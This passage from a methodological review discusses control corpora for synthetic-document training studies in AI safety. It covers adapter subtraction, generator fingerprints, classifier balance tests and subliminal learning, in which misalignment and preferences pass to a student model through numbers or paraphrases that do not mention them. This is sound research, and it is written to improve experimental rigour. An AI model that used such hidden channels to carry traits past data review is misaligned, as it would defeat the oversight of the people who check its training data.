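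Lowet and Kurzeja think that stories about careful work weaken a model's safety training because safety behaviour is fragile and almost any further training disturbs it. They cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can have this effect. Another possibility is that the model learns from the control corpus to help whoever asks. The corpus contains almost two thousand conversations in which somebody asks for help and gets it, and no moral dilemmas that would give the assistant a reason to hesitate.

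These explanations imply different estimates of the effect of the constitution corpus's content. If any generated text of this kind weakens safety, the constitution corpus does too, and a good control should share that side effect rather than leave behaviour unchanged. The effect of the content on the single-message tests would then be 31.9 + 12.7 = 44.6 points, and a comparison with the unmodified model would underestimate it. But if the control weakens safety because it contains so many examples of ready compliance, the constitution corpus doesn't share that side effect, and 44.6 is too high.

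The two arms also differed in training length. Lowet and Kurzeja allowed up to 16 passes over each corpus and stopped training an adapter once it no longer got better at predicting 128 held-out documents, which came from the constitution corpus in both arms. All the constitution adapters kept improving and used the full 16 passes, or about 720 million tokens, while all the control adapters stopped earlier. They reasoned that a control adapter should learn the form that the two corpora share without learning too much about careful work. Stopping early is sensible if the aim is to subtract the control, but it leaves the two arms unmatched in the quantity of training. They also chose the learning rates using the constitution corpus alone.

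### What subtracting the control does

A LoRA adapter is a matrix added to the model's weights, so one adapter can be subtracted from another. If W is the original weight matrix and the two adapters add C (constitution) and K (control), the modified weights are

W + C − K.

If C is the sum of a style part and a values part, and K is the sum of the same style part and a careful-work part, then C − K is the values part minus the careful-work part. The subtraction removes the shared style, but it also adds the reverse of anything specific to the control. Since the control made the model less safe, reversing its effect might by itself make the model safer. The improvement in long conversations, from 14.3 to 30.1 points, would then be partly due to the choice of control and not only to the constitution.

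Lowet and Kurzeja tested this in two ways. They first compared the direction of the control steering adapter with the direction in the model's activations most closely associated with refusing. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of at most about 0.02, where 1 means identical. This is fairly weak evidence, because nearly all pairs of directions in a 2,560-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. The control steering adapter also cut refusals on the harder harmless requests by more than 45 points in at least two of its three runs, so it clearly affected refusals in some other way.

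The second test, which attached the control adapter alone with its sign reversed (W − K), is better. The reversed control also weakened the model's safety and made it more compliant. If K were simply an instruction to refuse less, −K should have made the model refuse more.

An invented example shows how subtracting K could help even though −K alone does harm. Suppose that training on either corpus shifts the model's style by 3 units, and that a shift of x units in either direction lowers safety by x² points. The control (+3) and the reversed control (−3) then each lower safety by 9 points. The constitution adapter has the same +3 shift, but its content adds 20 points, so its net effect is +11. Subtracting the control removes the shift and raises the net effect to +20. Lowet and Kurzeja prefer essentially this explanation, and it fits the results reasonably well.

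However, −K might behave differently on top of C than it does alone. A direct test would be to subtract an adapter trained on a second neutral corpus about a very different subject. The benefit should stay about the same if it comes from removing shared style. If it changes a lot, something about careful work must be involved. The coding results give some indirect reassurance. Subtracting carefulness should presumably make a model write worse code, but the subtracted adapter did slightly better at coding than the constitution adapter.

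Subtracting one adapter from another gives a different result from subtracting their scores. In long conversations, the constitution adapter raised resistance by 14.3 points and the control adapter by 3.4, a difference of 10.9 points. With the caveats above, this difference estimates what the constitution's content adds to training. The adapter made by subtracting the control adapter from the constitution adapter raised resistance by 30.1 points. That adapter may be very useful to a developer, but its score doesn't measure the effect of the slice, because neither corpus produced it.

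### Arm-N

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, built a neutral corpus for a very different slice of training data. They wanted models to avoid irreversible damage to ecosystems even when an operator pressures them, for instance by threatening to shut them down. Their training documents describe how people, living systems and AI depend on each other. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote real scientific papers as accounts that bear on a decision, and a second model checked each case for relevance.

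Their control corpus, Arm-N, contains the same sort of careful writing about decisions but no living systems. The costs that its documents weigh concern things like capital, capacity and reliability. Northen and Wang also kept out people's jobs and health, because human welfare is part of what the main corpus is about. Arm-N has 557 documents of about 465 words each, and it matches the treatment arm on several features that a simple token count would miss:

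- the mix of genres (30% accounts of past cases, 26% advice, 22% analytical memos and 19% explainers)
- the structure of the reasoning
- the share of documents in which an AI discusses its own interests in the first person (about 12%)
- the share in which the cheap option turns out to be the right one (about 8%)

The last item matters because if the cheap option won in half of the control documents and almost never in the treatment documents, training on the control documents would teach the model to prefer cheap options.

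Northen and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B on each corpus and tested it on 40 ecological scenarios. They counted how often the model found an option that was good for people, nature and the AI, even though the scenarios were worded to encourage a worse choice.

| Model | Score | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0.550 | 22 of 40 |
| Ecological documents | 0.825 | 33 of 40 |
| Arm-N | 0.425 | 17 of 40 |

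They conclude that the gain of 0.275 over the untrained model comes from the ecological content, since similar writing without that content produced no gain. But the comparison that holds style and quantity fixed is the one between the two trained models, and it gives an effect of 0.825 − 0.425 = 0.40. In the notation of the first section, the 0.275 is the sum of two terms:

0.275 = 0.40 − 0.125,

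where 0.40 is the effect of the content and −0.125 is the effect of training on this kind of text at all.

With only 40 scenarios, the −0.125 difference amounts to five scenarios and could easily be chance. Treating the two scores as independent gives it a 95% interval of roughly −0.34 to 0.09. If the true value is zero, 0.275 and 0.40 are two noisy estimates of the same effect. The gap between the trained models has an interval of about 0.21 to 0.59, so it is much less likely to be due to the particular scenarios used. Neither interval accounts for differences between training runs, and there was only one run per corpus. Northen and Wang acknowledge that the control covers one model, one test and one run. Their main results come from other models and other tests, for which they have no neutral control.

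The two corpora may also differ in authorship. The paper names Claude Sonnet 5 as the writer of the ecological documents and records a source paper for each, but it does not say who wrote Arm-N or whether its cases are real. If a model invented them, the corpora differ in truthfulness as well as subject, and perhaps in which model wrote them. Invented documents can have their own effects, as Nutter and colleagues found when models trained on synthetic documents became much more likely to accept fictional organisations as real. A smaller issue is that Arm-N matches an ecological corpus of 557 documents, while the paper's current corpus has 934, so Northen and Wang probably built the control for an earlier version.

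If the drop in Arm-N's score is real, the subject of its documents might explain it. Hundreds of documents that weigh capital against reliability may teach a model to think in those terms. That arguably pushes the model toward the worse options on the test, which serve an operator's short-term targets. Arm-N would then be slightly closer to an opposite-message control than to a neutral one, and 0.40 would overstate what the ecological documents add.

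### Baking, bridges and a marker that does nothing

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used three neutral corpora instead of one. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice may cause it to misbehave in general, and they tried to prevent this with an invented marker. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems behave badly only when this marker is present. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the marker in its instructions, and tested it without the marker. They hoped the model would associate the bad behaviour with the marker and not show it when the marker was absent.

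Such documents might work for reasons unrelated to bad behaviour, perhaps just because they teach the model that the marker signals a special situation. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wrote documents about the same marker with safe topics. In the "Baking" documents, the AI relates every question to baking when the marker is present and otherwise answers normally. In the "Golden Gate" documents, it does the same with the Golden Gate Bridge. In the "Parity" documents, the marker makes no difference and the AI behaves well throughout.

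Each of these removes a different part of the original:

| Documents | The marker appears | It changes the AI's behaviour | The AI behaves badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe topics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baking, Golden Gate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity | Yes | No | No |

All three had an effect. The next table shows the average reduction in misaligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a model without such midtraining.

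| Documents | Harmful advice | Other kinds of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe topics | 31.5 | 20.3 |
| Safe topics | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Difference | 22.2 | 7.0 |

About 30% of the reduction in harmful advice, and about two thirds of the reduction in other misalignment, also occurred with documents that never mention unsafe behaviour. Using the marker during fine-tuning without any documents about it did not reduce misalignment, so the documents must have contributed something, perhaps a general lesson that behaviour can be confined to one context. That lesson can't fully explain the result for Parity, whose documents describe no change of behaviour. However, they do describe an AI acting well where it might have acted badly, which is much like the positive message in the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*.

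The result also depended on the model and the later training. With a 550-billion-parameter model, the safe-topic documents worked about as well as the unsafe ones, so the unsafe content had no clear effect of its own. When the researchers replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the 120-billion-parameter model, the safe topics often failed to contain the bad behaviour, while a mixture of all three unsafe topics contained it in every run.

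Part of that last difference may be due to variety. Every model trained on about 300 million tokens of these documents, but each safe corpus contained only about 147 million, so training went through each document about twice. The mixture of unsafe topics contained about 262 million tokens and needed little repetition. It also covered financial, medical and sporting advice, rogue behaviour and misuse, while each safe corpus had only one theme. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the wider range of documents may have helped. A closer control would have drawn about 262 million tokens equally from the three safe corpora, which would have matched the unsafe mixture in size and come closer to it in variety.

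### Who decides what is neutral?

A control subject with no obvious connection to the target factor can still affect the behaviour under study. In *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) midtrained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that express concern for animals, and used the same pipeline to write control documents about urban density. After instruction tuning, the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on a test of how models treat questions involving harm to animals, and the control model scored 44.8%. Urban density is a sensible choice in some ways because, like animal welfare, it is a debated public issue, so both corpora can contain arguments and policy proposals. But the control documents might praise protecting countryside and wildlife from development, which would tend to shrink the difference between the models, or treat land only as something for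 people to use, which would tend to widen it. A control about bicycle repair would avoid both problems but would contain far less argument about what society ought to do.

Survey researchers face the same choice when they give a control group something irrelevant to read. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published studies and found that researchers used these placebo texts inconsistently. They recommend averaging over many placebos when researchers don't know exactly which side effects the placebo should account for. They generated 5,000 texts with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and ran two experiments with 2,975 people in total. In one survey, some people read an argument about forgiving student loans, while others read a generated placebo. Porter and Velez present this method as a way for researchers to reduce their own role in choosing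 placebos.

Automation does not remove the choice entirely, because somebody has to prompt the model. In *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Crabtree and Marx had GPT-2 write 1,083,750 potential placebos from 4,335 opening phrases. The sentiment of the texts varied enormously with the race, religion, gender or political party mentioned in the opening. GPT-2 also exaggerated the biases in its training text. Current models write far better placebos and surely have different biases, but averaging over thousands of texts still can't remove a bias the texts all share.

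For training experiments, this means that 18,289 control documents are in one important sense a single choice. They vary in subject from cooking to astronomy, but they all come from one handbook and all portray competent, willing help. Running the training again doesn't test that choice either. Suppose the result for a neutral corpus varies with a standard deviation of r between training runs on the same corpus, and c between equally reasonable neutral corpora. With one run on each of K corpora, the average has a standard error of

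√((r² + c²) / K),

while K runs on a single corpus give

√(r² / K + c²).

If the standard deviation is r = 2 points between runs on the same corpus and c = 4 points between corpora (both invented values), five runs on one corpus leave an error of about 4.1 points, while one run on each of five corpora leaves 2.0. Repeated runs on one corpus reduce only the error from r and can't be used to estimate c, so the results look more precise than they are.

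Several neutral corpora would also help explain why a control has effects of its own. Lowet and Kurzeja could write a second handbook about, say, the history of buildings, with a corpus in which the AI character mostly describes things and nobody asks for help. If that control weakened safety as much as the first, the cause would probably be something common to training on generated text, which would affect the constitution adapters too. If it left safety unchanged, the most likely cause would be the willing help in the first control. Adapters for a 4-billion-parameter model take little compute to train, so most of the extra work would be writing and checking the documents.

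The corpora still have to be reasonable alternatives to each other. We learn little by adding a control about tax law to one about gardening if readers would regard both as obviously remote from the slice. Varying one doubtful feature at a time, as O'Brien and colleagues partly do with their safe topics, would be more informative. Choosing the corpora before seeing any results would also help, because a researcher with five neutral corpora could otherwise report whichever one gives the largest effect.

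## Visible traces of the generator and tests for them

A generator can write two corpora from nearly the same instructions and still repeat different patterns in each, such as the stock phrases that Lowet and Kurzeja had to thin out. Researchers can find many of these generator artifacts before training by comparing the two corpora directly.

### What a generator leaves in its text

Some traces are obvious to a reader, such as identical opening phrases, bullet points and bold headings. Others show up only across many documents. Generated text may have a narrower vocabulary and more even sentence lengths than human text, and it is often easier for other models to predict.

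The content can also contain traces of the generator. A generator may add background that its instructions never mentioned, such as real companies in a story about an invented AI. It also can't describe events that happened after its training ended, so references to recent news can separate web pages from generated ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes a similar problem in datasets for testing whether a model has seen a text, where a document's date alone can give the answer.

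Generators also make characteristic mistakes. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) includes several rewrites of a web page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, all by the same small model. One describes him as the first black fellow of the American Institute of Architects. Another describes him as joining the institute's "first Black Fellowship", which sounds like a scholarship programme. A third was supposed to be a mathematical word problem but is only a question about who Williams was.

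### Telling which model wrote a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how distinctive these habits are. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then altered the answers, in some cases with GPT-4o mini, and trained new classifiers on the altered text.

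| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words also put in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting kept, words replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is very informative. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But the classifier did nearly as well after paraphrasing and translation, which replace most of the words. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' responses also differ in meaning. The classifier may instead be relying on the number of points, their order and the amount of detail, which a paraphrase keeps but a summary mostly removes.

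This is a problem for paraphrase controls. If different models generated the two corpora, putting both through one paraphraser gives them the same final generator but doesn't remove the traces of the original models, so the factor g is only partly matched.

Those five models date from 2024, but newer ones are also easy to tell apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler classifier to distinguish eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The classifier scored 81% on the original answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It scored 72% on paraphrases and 56% on paraphrases without formatting, punctuation, capitals or the first and last words.

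Accuracy also depended on the task. It was 95% for arguments and advice but only 36% when the models rewrote a text they had been given. Rewriting leaves a model less freedom, so edited documents probably carry weaker traces than documents written from scratch, although part of the drop may be due to the classifier having been trained on other sets of prompts. These scores are for single answers, but a model in training can learn from a weak trace that recurs in thousands of documents.

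Models pick up such habits. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. A classifier could tell the two copies' own answers apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling those two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

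### How much the choice of generator matters

A change in writing style may not affect what a model knows or can do. Niklaus and colleagues tested this for pretraining while developing FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web pages. In a typical run, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half from good-quality web pages and half from rewrites of web pages. They varied the rewriting prompt, the generator or the source pages, and averaged the trained model's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

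| What they varied | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (12 prompts, Gemma 3 1B as generator) | 11.81 | 15.31 | 3.50 |
| Generator family (6 families, average of 4 prompts) | 14.49 | 16.55 | 2.06 |
| Source pages (4 sources, "tutorial" prompt) | 12.99 | 14.77 | 1.78 |
| Generator size (Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters) | 13.80 | 15.31 | 1.51 |

The prompt mattered most, although twelve prompts would tend to show a wider range than four sources even if prompts were no more important. About half of the difference between the best and worst generator families came from a single reading test, SQuAD v2.

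To see how much of this could be chance, Niklaus and colleagues trained 72 models with different random starting weights and data orders. Among models of the same size trained partly on rewritten text, scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.20 points, so two single runs have to differ by about half a point before the difference is unlikely to be chance. The smallest generator was clearly worse than the others. The four larger Gemma models scored between 14.68 and 15.31, and their order changed when the researchers trained bigger models on their output, so there may be no real difference between them.

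In the same 72 runs, replacing half of the ordinary web text with tables made from web pages raised scores by 4.7 to 5.2 points, more than any range above. Some of this gain may come from training on text that resembles the benchmarks, with short questions and explicit answers. An experimenter who put the target factor into generated tables and used plain web text as the control would wrongly attribute a large gain from the format to that factor.

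Niklaus and colleagues think SmolLM2 was the best generator because its output was more varied. Of 10,000 mathematics problems by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings, even though only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen 3. But the other generators don't fit this explanation well. Gemma 3 had 1,857 openings but the second-lowest average score, while Falcon 3 had only 476 and the second-highest. SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks, which may be the better explanation.

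These are all benchmark scores, so they provide little evidence about whether the generator affects, for example, a model's willingness to deceive. But they suggest that using the same generator in both arms isn't enough if the prompts ask for different kinds of document.

### Comparing length, vocabulary and repetition

The easiest balance checks are counts. A researcher can compare the distributions of document length, sentence length and formatting in the two corpora, since corpora with the same average length can still differ if one mixes very short and very long documents. Counting the most common openings and repeated phrases will catch repetition like that in Qwen 3's problems.

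To compare vocabulary, it helps to list the words whose frequencies differ most between the two corpora. Some will reflect the target factor, such as "concealed" in articles about a deceptive AI. If "moreover" or "crucial" is also near the top, that difference is probably unintended. Comparing two random halves of one corpus shows how much difference to expect by chance.

### Comparing the loss

The next check is how well a reference model predicts each corpus. For a corpus of N tokens, the average loss is

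L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the reference model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e to the power L. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Training reduces a model's prediction loss, so a model usually changes less when it trains on text it already predicts well. Two corpora with the same number of tokens can therefore change the model by different amounts. Zhao and colleagues found that generated text usually has a lower perplexity than the human text it imitates, because the generated text is simpler.

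The result of a perplexity comparison depends on the reference model. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained small models on C4 and FineWeb, two large collections of web pages. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on new C4 text and 39.2 on FineWeb. The model trained on FineWeb had a perplexity of 34.2 on C4 and 34.4 on FineWeb, so by that measure the collections look closely matched. One sensible reference is the model that the experiment will train, before training starts, since training will reduce that model's loss. A second, unrelated model would help catch differences that the first one misses.

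The target factor can itself raise the loss. For example, a model that has learned typical baking temperatures will have a higher loss on the claim that cakes need 450°F. A researcher can delete such claims, along with the matching passages in the control documents, and compare the loss on the remaining text.

### Training a classifier to tell the corpora apart

Counts and losses only detect differences that somebody thought to measure, or that affect the average. A classifier can search more widely. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

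1. Take equal numbers of documents from the two corpora and label each with its corpus.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Work out how likely that accuracy would be if the corpora came from the same distribution.

If the corpora come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on n test documents is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). To reject that hypothesis at the 5% level, the classifier has to score above 52.6% on 1,000 documents or above 50.8% on 10,000. If its true accuracy is 52%, a test with 1,000 documents would detect the difference only about 35% of the time, while one with 10,000 would detect it about 99% of the time.

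This assumes the documents are independent, which generated documents often aren't. If the generator wrote ten documents from one scenario, all ten should go on the same side of the split, or the classifier may just recognise the scenario. Modarres and colleagues likewise kept all answers to a prompt together. The ten documents also provide less evidence than ten independent ones, so the real threshold is higher.

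The classifier's input must exclude the target content. Given complete articles about deceptive and honest AIs, the classifier would learn that "concealed" appears in one corpus and score near 100%, even if the articles matched in every other way. A researcher can remove the sentences that express the target factor, or give the classifier only punctuation, formatting and common words like "the" and "of". Replacing the important words with blanks is riskier, because the classifier can use the number of blanks to tell the corpora apart.

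Some differences in subject are deliberate or hard to avoid, and reweighting can correct for them. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) gives a version of the classifier test for whether two samples differ once other variables are held fixed. If 60% of the treatment documents are news articles, compared with 40% of the control documents, giving each control news article a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and every other control document a weight of 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 makes the proportions equal. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the share of news.

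### What a high or low score means

High classifier accuracy doesn't necessarily make a control useless. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier that distinguished C4 from FineWeb with 87% accuracy, although both consist of ordinary web pages and two machine learning researchers who tried the same task averaged only 63%. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy to 72%. The next step is to check which features the classifier relies on and which documents it classifies most confidently. If it relies on a stock phrase, the researcher can fix the prompt and regenerate the documents.

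After such repairs, it is better to test the corpora with a different kind of classifier, because the repairs may have removed only the differences that the first one could detect. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a generator trained to produce natural-looking text reduced a word-count classifier to 50.2%, practically chance, but a small neural network still scored 58.9% on the same text.

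A classifier score near chance shows only that the corpora match on the features the classifier could detect with the data it had. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* adds that corpora that are hard to tell apart on average may still contain unusual documents that are easy to assign to one corpus. A few hundred such documents would barely affect overall accuracy.

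Many published datasets fail even simple checks. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe mismatches in most of the text and image benchmarks it examined, all of which were meant to compare data a model was trained on with data it wasn't. However, a classifier can't show whether a difference matters for training, which Xin's GooseReason audit tried to test.

### Correcting for differences that remain

If real and generated text unavoidably differ, researchers can try to measure the difference and allow for it. Zhao and colleagues did this for a test of whether a model was trained on an author's documents. The test compares those documents with similar ones that the model can't have been trained on. Authors rarely have suitable documents for this comparison, so the researchers generated them.

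They first tried to make the generated text as similar as possible to the real text. They cut the author's documents into pieces of at most 64 tokens, shuffled them, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on some of the pieces. They then gave the model the beginning of each remaining piece and had it generate a new ending. A neural network could barely distinguish the real endings from the generated ones (52.2%), whereas it had easily recognised GPT-4's paraphrases.

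Next, they trained two classifiers to separate the real endings from the generated ones. The first took only the text as input. The second also took scores for how well the suspect model predicted the text. Both can use whatever traces the generator left, so if the second does better, the extra information must come from the suspect model.

| Author's blog posts | Text only | Text and model's scores | p-value |
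|---|---|---|---|
| Used to train the model | 53.8% | 55.6% | 0.01 |
| Not used | 53.8% | 53.9% | 0.13 |

In a further test on 16 parts of the Pile, a large collection of training text, the method gave the right answer for every part, both with documents the model had trained on and with documents it hadn't. A few results were close, with p-values as low as 0.06 for unseen documents. Without the text-only comparison, the test falsely flagged unseen documents as training data.

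The correction failed when the generated text was too different. With GPT-4's paraphrases as the unseen documents, the text-only classifier was already so accurate that adding the model's scores did not improve it, and the test failed to detect the documents the model had trained on. This is a good reason to reduce generator artifacts in a matched control first and correct only for those that remain.

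Short endings are also easier to imitate than whole documents. Fine-tuning a generator on the slice, as Zhao and colleagues did with the author's text, would teach it to reproduce the target factor. To produce a control, the generator would have to train on documents of the same kind without that factor.

### Traces inside the trained model

A uniform corpus can leave a trace in a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text, even when that text is unrelated to the corpus. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, 20 of them on synthetic documents about false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes.

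The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. They converted this average difference into related words. For the cake model, these included "culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with cooking. When the researchers scaled up the difference and added it to the model's activations, the model wrote recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

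GPT-5 received these activation results and could question both versions of the model five times. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by being slightly biased toward baking on every input. To test this, they reset three models' activations along the direction of the trace to the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The result for the third model was unclear, because resetting other directions affected it about as much.

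The trace comes from whatever all the documents have in common, so it probably reflects their subject and format more than words the generator tends to overuse. A neutral corpus on another subject would then leave a different trace. After training both arms, a researcher could apply the same method to the difference between the two models. If the resulting words are about gardening or home repair, the control has introduced that subject.

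Adding 4,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Minder and colleagues caution that other side effects of narrow training may remain.

Mixing in ordinary text can also weaken what a model learns from the documents. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared after the first 4,000 ordinary documents, but the model also believed the false facts less. Belief fell much less in the other two models in this test. Both arms of an experiment therefore need the same proportion of ordinary text, and a researcher who finds no effect after heavy mixing should check that the treatment model still learned the intended content.

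## Hidden traits carried by generated and paraphrased text

Two corpora can look alike to readers and to a simple classifier and still train different behaviour into a model. The clearest evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's text even though the text doesn't mention the trait. Any generator could pass on traits this way, so every control that a model writes or rewrites could have this problem.

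### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They gave a model a system prompt telling it that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, without the system prompt, on the rest. According to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the second copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the first model wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Models that they had fine-tuned to be misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

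The control student was trained on numbers that the same model had written without the trait. This was a very close match by the standards of the earlier sections, because both arms had the same generator, format and quantity.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 sequences per teacher. In Qwen2.5-7B, students of a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for control students. But the effect varied a lot. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost none. Some Qwen students even moved the wrong way, and named elephants, dogs or tigers less often than control students did after training on numbers from teachers that supposedly loved those animals.

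They also trained a classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers. Its AUROC was 0.53, which they describe as near chance, although the panda preference did transfer. With 3,000 test sequences of each kind, chance alone would usually give a score within about 0.015 of 0.5, so 0.53 may reflect a real difference. Many researchers would still accept a difference that small in a matched control.

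Corpora that are easy to tell apart can also differ in ways unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a classifier using word counts perfectly separated a biased teacher's plans from the base model's. The teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, and the base model's about 65. Control teachers wrote in the same short form, but their students behaved much like the untrained model in multi-turn tests, so the short form can't explain the unsafe behaviour.

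### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes it, if a student takes a small enough step toward imitating the teacher, on any data, that step can't make the student worse on the teacher's own training objective.

A simplified version shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights, with δ small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If training minimises half the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first step, with learning rate η, is

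Δ = η JᵀJδ.

Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The input affects only J, and the product can't be negative for any J. So even if the input is a list of numbers, the student moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives no longer match the teacher's, and the product can have either sign.

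The theorem guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size, so the effect may be too small to notice. It also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, while the owl teacher had only a different prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, help explain how a prompt alone can pass on a trait. They measured the average shift in the model's activations caused by a prompt such as "You love cats". Students still acquired the trait when this shift was added to an unprompted model as it wrote numbers, but acquired almost none of it when the prompt was kept and the shift removed. Fine-tuning had given the students a similar shift, and undoing it removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. They report the same mechanism for code and paraphrases.

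Blank and colleagues also found that preferences for rabbits and frogs did not transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, apparently because a constant shift in activations could not produce them. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later transferred both preferences strongly in the same model with a smaller adapter and a tuned learning rate. A failed transfer under one set of training settings is therefore weak evidence that a trait can't transfer.

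The signal may be in only a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced it to places where teachers with different traits would write different digits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding those tokens from training eliminates the effect. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher. Training on only the 12% of tokens that were marked gave 1.17 times the usual transfer, and training on all the other tokens gave 0.14 times.

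In small models, the frequency of each number can carry part of the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, took sequences from a model without the trait and replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's frequencies. These sequences produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in models with 160 million parameters, but only 5 to 36% in models with a billion. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. Comparing frequencies between corpora, as the previous section recommends, would therefore catch some hidden signals and miss others.

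### The faithful-paraphrase study

Researchers who use paraphrase controls assume that a model can reword a text without adding anything that affects training. Gisler and colleagues tested a close version of this assumption. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify things. GPT-4.1 nano then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times under strict instructions to preserve the meaning. In one condition, they also used a system prompt to tell it that it loved a particular animal and should imbue its answers with that love. In the neutral condition, they gave it no system prompt.

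The researchers had GPT-4o-mini score each paraphrase for faithfulness and discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They also removed refusals, comments about the task and words associated with the animal. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, each paired with the request that produced it. They then asked every resulting model 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times.

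They repeated the experiment for dolphins and eagles with sentences that disparaged the animal, such as one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the students of prompted teachers chose the animal than the students of neutral teachers did.

| Animal | Source sentences | Gain (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated | 19.1 | under 0.001 |
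| Eagle | Unrelated | 11.1 | under 0.001 |
| Owl | Unrelated | 3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | Unrelated | 2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | Unrelated | 2.1 | 0.026 |
| Dolphin | Disparaging | 18.1 | under 0.001 |
| Eagle | Disparaging | 12.8 | under 0.001 |

The dolphin and eagle results are large. The wolf result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five animals. All the p-values come from variation between questions, so they don't account for differences between training runs.

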